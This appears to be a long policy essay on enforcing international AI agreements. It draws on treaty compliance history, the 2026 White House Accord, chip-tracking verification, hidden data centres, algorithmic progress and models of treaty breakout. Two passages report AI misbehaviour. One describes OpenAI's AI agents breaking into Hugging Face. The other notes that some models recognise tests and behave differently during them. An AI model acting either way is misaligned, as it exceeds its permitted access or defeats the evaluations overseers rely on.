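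They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes (give or take 3,000) more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, because much of the world had no station close enough to detect emissions.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders.

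Emissions then fell quickly. In a second paper, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues found a drop of about 18,000 tonnes in one year, which brought the total back to roughly its level before the violation. A companion paper that year, by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, found that eastern China's annual emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes since 2014–2017. New foam releases its gas slowly, so some of the damage was still to come. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the violation had left between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes in foam and other products.

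Supporters of the managerial approach can claim part of this success. The parties asked scientists for more information and discussed the problem with China, but they never formally found China in violation or suspended its rights. Negotiation worked with the Chinese government, but the companies producing illegally were cheating deliberately, and the government stopped them through inspections and criminal cases.

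The Chinese government also had little reason to protect the foam makers. The violations saved a few companies some money but exposed China to international embarrassment over a treaty that had already paid it large sums to close its CFC factories. If the army had needed CFC-11 for a new weapon, a paper in *Nature* would probably have achieved much less.

### Sixteen years late

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its first members until April 2007 to destroy their stockpiles, with one possible extension of up to five years. The United States had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents and Russia about 40,000. Both governments received the extension but missed the new deadline of April 2012, by which time the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia about 62 per cent.

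The reasons Russia and the United States were late to destroy their chemical weapons were much like those on the managerial school's list. Russia was short of money after the Soviet collapse and did not open its first destruction plant until the end of 2002. In the United States, residents near some depots feared the smoke from incinerators, and Congress told the army to look for other methods. The plants that used them, in Colorado and Kentucky, were the last to finish.

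The treaty offered no further extension, so in December 2011 the members had to decide how to treat two powerful violators. They let the destruction continue on the condition that each state set a completion date, report on its progress to every regular session of the Executive Council, accept visits by Council representatives and keep paying for inspectors to watch the work. The vote was 101 to 1. Iran, the only opponent, wanted a firmer response to the American delay.

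Help also mattered. The United States, which was itself behind schedule, joined Germany, Britain and others in paying for a large part of Russia's destruction plants. Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons in September 2017, ten years after the original deadline, and the United States did so in July 2023, sixteen years after it.

A stricter response would probably have accomplished less. Suspending Russia's vote would not have helped it build a destruction plant, and threats might have made the US Army rush and endanger its workers and neighbours. Leniency did set a precedent that powerful states could miss the treaty's most important deadline without penalty. But members could see that both stockpiles were shrinking, so the delay gave neither country much military benefit.

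### Lateness and deception

China, Russia and the United States accepted that the rule applied to them. None had much to gain as a state from letting the violation continue, and each could return to compliance without exposing itself to attack or threatening its leaders' hold on power. Outsiders could check whether compliance was improving by measuring the air or watching weapons being incinerated.

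The Assad government was different because its reports were part of the deception, and each round of consultation gave it more time. Technical help could not fix a declaration that officials had deliberately left incomplete. Since 2025, a new government has opened sites and handed over documents under the same treaty, which suggests that the earlier failure was due in large part to the Assad government's intent.

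Intent was only part of the explanation, because the OPCW's members were also divided over how to respond. Trapp judges that the organisation managed violations well until the attacks in Syria.

Sorting governments into honest and dishonest ones is risky, as Russia's case shows. Less than six months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, someone attacked Sergei Skripal with a Novichok agent. If Western governments are right to blame Russia, it was cooperating over the weapons it had declared while hiding others. The verified destruction was still worthwhile, but it did not show that Russia was complying with the rest of the treaty.

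An offer of help can sometimes separate parties that are struggling to comply from those that are hiding something. Suppose a hundred parties have failed to file a declaration. Ninety are struggling, and 81 of them would accept experts at their sites. The other ten are hiding something, and only two of them would accept. Of the 17 that refuse, eight (47 per cent) are hiding something, compared with 10 per cent of the original group. A refusal would therefore justify a much closer look, but not yet a punishment. The offer has to include access to a party's sites, because a party with something to hide can safely accept a training course in another country.

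### The White House Accord

The managerial approach is already the main American policy towards the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", or White House Accord. The Accord is not an agreement between states, but it previews how one might work, because any such agreement would have to change what these companies do.

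Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Accord has four points. The companies promise internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promise to give the staff who oversee models enough authority to prevent hacking and similar conduct, to admit outside evaluators, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress.

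President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a more favorable commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework a positive step in many ways. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was only a start.

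The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then it must also announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance.

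Deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on time, give it little access and still meet the hiring deadline. The standards are also internal to each company, so one company's minimum may be much lower than another's.

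The Accord also has no counterpart to the Implementation Committee. If a company and its auditor disagree about what the Accord requires, no standing body can settle the matter for all six companies. The company's board committee will hear about problems first, and its members answer to shareholders. Published reports from each auditor, in a common format, would partly make up for this.

### Have companies kept earlier promises?

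Companies' compliance with an earlier set of voluntary commitments has been measured. Fifteen AI companies made these commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments covered testing, security, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-made content, among other things.

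Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

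The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent and Nvidia 50. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did well where a promise suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 per cent in one place, but the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

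These numbers measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies did. A company can guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it, perhaps because details would help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores could also overstate what some companies did. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. Some of the high marks for labelling AI-made images and sound went to companies that made neither.

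The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, while the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the promises required little change from those companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The guidance may have helped, but the members were also among the richest and most experienced developers.

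Later results were also mixed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised that by February 2025 they would publish plans for handling severe risks. In December 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted published plans from twelve of the twenty companies that had made the promise. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academic researchers, reported that developers' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had also changed their questions, so not all of the fall reflects a change in the companies.

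### Which AI violations could help cure?

Vague promises are the easiest to fix. The two researchers who scored the 2023 commitments initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, nearly a quarter, and blamed much of this on the wording. It is hard to tell whether a company has "empowered" a safety team when nobody has specified the team's powers. Some commitments were also aimed at the wrong companies. For example, firms that mostly did not develop models were asked for strong protection of model weights.

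Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how one vague word can cause a dispute. Google opened the model to the public as an "experimental" version and published a safety document only weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google maintained that it was keeping them. A standing body could have ruled that a model is released when the public can use it, whatever the label, so that a company that later did the same thing could not claim the rule was unclear.

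Help should also improve weak security, at least when the developer lacks skill or money. A company already wants to prevent the theft of a model that was expensive to train. Governments could share warnings about attackers and lend specialists, and a larger developer could advise a smaller one. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after making a commitment, which would show early who needs help.

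Security failures can also come from haste rather than a lack of expertise. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If that account is right, OpenAI already had experts who could see the problem, and more training would have done little while managers were in a hurry.

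Openness might still help if the hurry came from fear of rivals. Two laboratories that would both prefer to spend three more months on testing may each skip it because they expect the other to. Trustworthy reports from outside auditors could then slow both down. The same is true of two governments if each would rather stop than win the race.

Help, openness and negotiation can make matters worse if a violator is trying to get ahead of the other members, because they give it time. Old nerve agent stored in an inspected depot does not become more useful to its owner, so the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could let the United States finish destroying its stockpile sixteen years late. A state that asked for six more months to close a forbidden AI training programme might finish training the model in that time.

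## How much forbidden AI development could go undetected?

Other governments can offer help or negotiate only once they know about a violation, and the one they would most need to find is a secret programme to train a forbidden model. A programme big enough to break several of the proposed limits could fit in a building that satellites would probably overlook. It is harder to say whether it could also produce a dangerous model, because nobody knows how much computing that takes, and the amount falls every year.

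### Why proposals count chips

Proposals usually limit compute because it depends on physical chips. Data and algorithms also drive progress, but they are information, which someone can copy and carry away. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), focuses on chips for this reason.

Training a large model also takes many chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the biggest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers often count chips in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. At half its top speed, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of that size would need about 13,000 H100s for three months and draw about 13 megawatts of power.

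Few companies can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns, and that three firms supply the fast memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

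Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips and control the ones they know about. They expect governments to fail first at finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

### What inspectors could check

Verification would start with a register of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could begin immediately if governments admitted foreign inspectors, who would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips might report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else, so manufacturers would first have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

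Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it to check that the log was accurate. The data centre would then have to show that too little unexplained computing time remained for a forbidden training run.

The lower the limit, the more exact this accounting must be. In a month, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time, and at a site ten times larger, more than 99.6 per cent. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the 10,000 chips could not exceed it in three years of continuous use. Rerunning the sample also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

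A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could give a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but only a very slow link to everything else. The group could still run existing models but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

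They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and record or restrict its work, in a case that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they expected engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still lists checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research first. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to develop such tools in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*.

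Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start without new technology. Spying on computer networks might reveal what a secret project's models can do, but this is less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later edition of Scher and Thiergart's report, rates the feasibility of such spying as medium and estimates that it would take one to three years.

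Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, although most of the methods they examined need years of development. Harack and colleagues seem more pessimistic about the present. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

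Much of the difference comes from what each report assumes about access. Scher and Thiergart assume that inspectors can enter data centres to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so the checks must protect those secrets. They also assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspections would have to cover small data centres too.

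Inspectors could verify more easily that a data centre was off than that it was doing only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubts. But a shutdown would stop every legitimate use of the chips, so governments would be reluctant to order one.

An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that better tools for detecting forbidden training will also reveal more about a country's other uses of AI. Restricting what inspectors can see leaves some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks.

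### The limits in a proposed halt

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades.

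The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of a finished model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI systems, including those trained with more compute than the draft would allow.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the largest runs have used at least a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose it mainly because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a more capable model than it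 does now.

The draft would also forbid clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The rule is meant to bring every cluster large enough to matter under the checks on chip use. A single unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could still break the ban, but only slowly. At the speed assumed above, it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

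Other proposals set much higher limits. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify a limit on training compute. One would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would require a licence from 10²⁵ and ban runs only above 10²⁷. A run a thousand times larger than MIRI's draft allows could therefore be legal under another plan, with a licence. The lower limit gives more protection if fairly small models turn out to be dangerous, but inspectors would have many more violations to find.

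### How large could a secret project be?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, because those chips may well belong to many different owners.

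Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres are easy to spot because of their cooling equipment. Smaller ones are harder to spot. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s.

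The table lists what they say is visible at each size, alongside the compute the chips could supply in a year if each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer might see | Compute in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
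| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Even the container could break MIRI's limit in about four months. A site with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about the same time, and it would look much like other commercial buildings. If a state actively concealed its project, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

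MIRI's 16-chip rule therefore covers clusters about 600 times smaller than those satellites reliably reveal. To enforce it, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records, company declarations and informants. Satellite images also show little of what happens inside a building. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

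A much larger estimate comes from AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and let each other check their data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because the chips sit in enormous data centres or appear in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia.

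A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates how much AI compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. It gives 80 per cent confidence that China could take between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was about 1.5 million H100s' worth, before accounting for the chance of detection. The team behind the estimate says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

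A million and a half is at least fifteen times the size of the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider in detail. They start from the chips that exist now and from what outsiders can learn from public sources, whereas the scenario assumes that the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by the start of 2029, so a million and a half would be less than one per cent of the total. The scenario also assumes that the American government carries out its side competently and that companies must cooperate. If either assumption failed, China could presumably hide more.

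The AI Futures Project finds its estimate fairly reassuring. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, its plan relies on open projects having so much more compute that a secret one could not keep up. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. In one year, 1.5 million H100s could perform nearly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, several hundred times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A secret project of that size would be minor if legal ones were a hundred times bigger, but under a halt it could be the most powerful in the world because no legal project would be that large.

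### How soon would anyone notice?

Published estimates give more information about how large a secret project could be than about how long it could stay secret. The latter probably depends most on whether people expose the project. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in verifying a halt on AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding them. That would fit the history of secret nuclear and biological programmes, which outsiders often discovered through spies or defectors.

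Governments could give whistleblowers more reason to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, along with guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

A secret project's chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. A project with 100 staff would then have a 63 per cent chance of exposure within a year, compared with less than 10 per cent for a project with 10 staff. The real probabilities are unknown, and a government could lower them by screening and watching its staff.

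Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could currently advance AI, so an intelligence agency could notice if several prominent ones stopped publishing or disappeared from their jobs. Tracking researchers becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few experts, so the agency would have fewer people to recruit as informants, interview or overhear.

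Research is also harder to catch than training. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than the computing capacity of eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to surpass existing models would eventually need more chips.

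Inspectors might also catch a secret project when it tried to use a monitored data centre. A team that made discoveries on a few hidden chips might want to apply those discoveries in a larger training run there. If inspectors reviewed the code for every such run, they could notice methods that nobody had published or declared. These reviews would not detect a project that used only its own chips.

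### Why a limit has to keep falling

Better algorithms and data let developers do more with the same compute every year, so governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that more and more small, unmonitored clusters would also become large enough to matter. If a single home computer could eventually train a dangerous model, rules based on compute would probably become unworkable.

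Suppose a secret project has one hundredth of the compute it needs, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year. The project can catch up without adding a chip in

*t* = log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years.

If the requirement falls threefold each year, *t* is about 4.2 years. Researchers have commonly used this rate, and recent measurements mostly agree with it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four of these measurements. In one, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for the first, main stage of training halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. In another, the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of scientific knowledge fell 3.2-fold per year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

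These measurements leave out much of what has recently made models better, including cleaner training data and the further training that teaches them to reason. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho tries to include all such improvements, and his best guess is a tenfold fall per year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He warns that this guess might change from day to day.

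MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, then averages the trends using weights its author chose by judgement. The estimate measures how quickly later developers can match existing capabilities.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
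|---|---|---|
| Main training stage, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 4.7 years |
| Running open models, hardware effects removed | 3.2-fold | 3.9 years |
| All training, including better data (best guess) | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Matching an existing model | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The latest measured rate barely changes the figure of about four years, but a careful government should plan for two. The 60-fold rate is a poor guide to how soon a project could build something that nobody has built before, but it is more relevant to a project trying to reproduce an ability that exists elsewhere.

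Detection would become harder long before those years had passed. At a threefold rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after, so it would soon be too small for satellites to recognise. After four years it would need about 120, only slightly more than the container holds. To give the same protection, MIRI's limit on cluster size would have to fall just as quickly, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three.

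Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban both large training runs and research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery might come without warning.

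Nobody knows how far a ban would slow this progress. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If the yearly improvement then fell from threefold to 1.2-fold, a hundredfold gap would take 25 years to close. A few talented people with a handful of chips, or AI systems that could do research on their own, might make faster progress.

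Some evidence suggests that progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains come from a few innovations that help large models more than small ones. In experiments described by Ho, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers would benefit less from these innovations if a treaty kept their runs small. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about larger models assume the trend continues to 100,000 times that much compute.

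The AI Futures Project's plan instead tightly restricts new algorithms but lets open projects add chips, because a secret project can steal an idea much more easily than a data centre. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the extra compute to dry tinder because its owners could quickly turn it to forbidden research if the deal collapsed.

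### When training compute misses the point

A limit on training compute works less well now that a model's abilities can improve after training. Many current models reason through a problem before answering, and they often do better with more compute for that reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these methods improve a model's capabilities after training.

Developers can therefore trade compute used to train a model for compute used to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the compute needed for each run by about a factor of ten. Conversely, a developer who cut training compute that much could make up for it by using about ten times as much compute on each answer. That would be ruinously expensive for a company with a billion users, but a secret laboratory that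 needed answers to a few hundred hard questions could afford it. The trade has limits, since a weak model will fail to solve some problems however long it runs.

The capacity of chips to run AI models is also growing faster than their raw speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A register that records only operations per second would miss much of that growth.

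A training limit comes too late if developers have already trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people run models too, which would require much more intrusive checks. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a hidden cluster too small to train a leading model might still run a stolen one.

Distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the measure further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. If inspectors counted only the compute used to train the copy, they would miss about 97 per cent of the total used for both models.

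A treaty could also count the teacher's compute, but inspectors would need to know where the training data came from. Scher notes that methods for proving which data went into a model still need research. Companies can make copying harder by restricting access to their strongest models, and the Institute for Progress wants American agencies to help them. Distillation mostly brings a copy close to its teacher's abilities, so under a halt it would spread existing abilities more than create new ones. But those abilities could include AI research, which a secret project could use to develop better algorithms.

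Governments could test models instead of counting operations. Scher suggests looking for capability gains that a developer's declared chips and methods do not explain. Such a gain would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because capabilities are hard to predict. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. A state that had trained a model in secret would also have no reason to submit it for testing.

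## How much cheating can an AI restriction absorb before it loses its value?

Inspectors would probably miss some forbidden AI projects, and a few governments might break the rules openly. Whether an agreement would still be worth having depends on how harm grows with the number of violators. If a tenth of the parties cheat, they might cause a tenth of the harm the agreement is meant to prevent, or nearly all of it.

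### When harm adds up

Misuse and unsafe products mostly do harm in proportion to how common they are. Suppose that in each of twenty countries, carelessly built models help criminals commit 1,000 serious frauds a year, or 20,000 in total. If eighteen countries enforce a safety rule and two ignore it, 2,000 frauds remain, so the agreement keeps 90 per cent of its benefit. Each further country that cheats reduces the benefit by another 5 percentage points, so the agreement weakens gradually rather than suddenly failing. If inspections and lost products cost the world as much as 5,000 frauds, the agreement would still be worth having if fourteen countries cheated.

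The 90 per cent figure assumes that each country accounts for an equal share of the frauds and that criminals don't switch to the cheats' models. If the two cheats had accounted for 60 per cent of the frauds, the agreement could prevent only 40 per cent. Criminals might also switch, since the cheats' models are easy to use from abroad. With equal shares, if a quarter of the frauds in the other eighteen countries were committed with those models instead of stopping, 6,500 frauds would remain, and the agreement would prevent about two-thirds of the total.

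### When one violator can cause a disaster

A single project might be enough if the danger is losing control of a superintelligence or an engineered pandemic. If each of *n* projects has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table compares a race among twenty developers with an agreement that two of them break.

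| Risk per project | Twenty racers | Two cheats | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% | 89% |
| 5% | 64% | 10% | 85% |
| 20% | 99% | 36% | 64% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 75% | 25% |

If each project that violates the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, the agreement works nearly as well as it does against fraud. But with a 50 per cent chance each, two such projects create a 75 per cent chance of disaster, and reducing them to one would still leave a 50 per cent chance.

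Much of the disagreement over how much cheating is tolerable comes from different estimates of how dangerous each AI project is. MIRI, which considers the danger extreme, warns that one reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out the sacrifices of every member. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent per project can accept an agreement that some projects evade, even if they share MIRI's view of how well inspections work.

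The independence assumption is reasonable for disasters caused by each laboratory's own mistakes, but developers use similar methods and may share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone's methods are unsafe. If they are, each project has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster; otherwise there is no danger. Each project still carries a 5 per cent risk overall, but twenty racers now create a risk of 10 per cent instead of 64. Two cheats create a risk of 7.5 per cent, so the agreement removes only a quarter of the risk. If a shared flaw made disaster certain, one project would be as dangerous as twenty, and unless every cheat stopped, the agreement could only provide more time to find the flaw.

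The length of the violation matters too. If each developer poses a 5 per cent risk per year, two cheats that carry on for ten years create the same 64 per cent risk as twenty racers do in one year. Cheats may also be more dangerous than open developers, since they have to hide from outside auditors and may be in a hurry. But for two cheats to match twenty racers over the same period, each would have to pose a risk of about 40 per cent, eight times that of each racer.

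### When the danger is losing a lead

A government may worry more about a rival getting ahead than about accidents. In that case, the number of cheaters matters less than how far one of them can get before the other parties find out and resume work.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it draws closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model is not independent evidence for them.

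The model is more useful for showing what happens as a pause continues. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that computing capacity doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after one year would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country's models had improved in the meantime. To stay ahead, the leader has to discover the cheating and resume its own development within that time. Inspectors who took ten months to notice the cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

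A closer rival would catch up sooner. One with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. If two countries paused at the same level, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated. The agreement's value would then depend on how long a lead a country needed to do something decisive.

Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In the main example, each government values compliance at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A government that cheats therefore risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, so deterrence requires a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time (0.7 ÷ 2.2). At that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so an agreement that deters a calculating government can still give poor protection against one that misjudges the odds.

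Governments must also be willing to pay for the inspections. In Gan's example, they are willing until about month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are unsuitable for planning. The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable, and it suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

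Being overtaken may not be decisive, however. In the same model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full three-year pause, the follower pulls ahead. Yet the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at about month 40, because its research is much faster and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. The follower benefits from the breakout only if it can use its temporary lead for something lasting.

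### Is breakout too easy for a treaty to survive?

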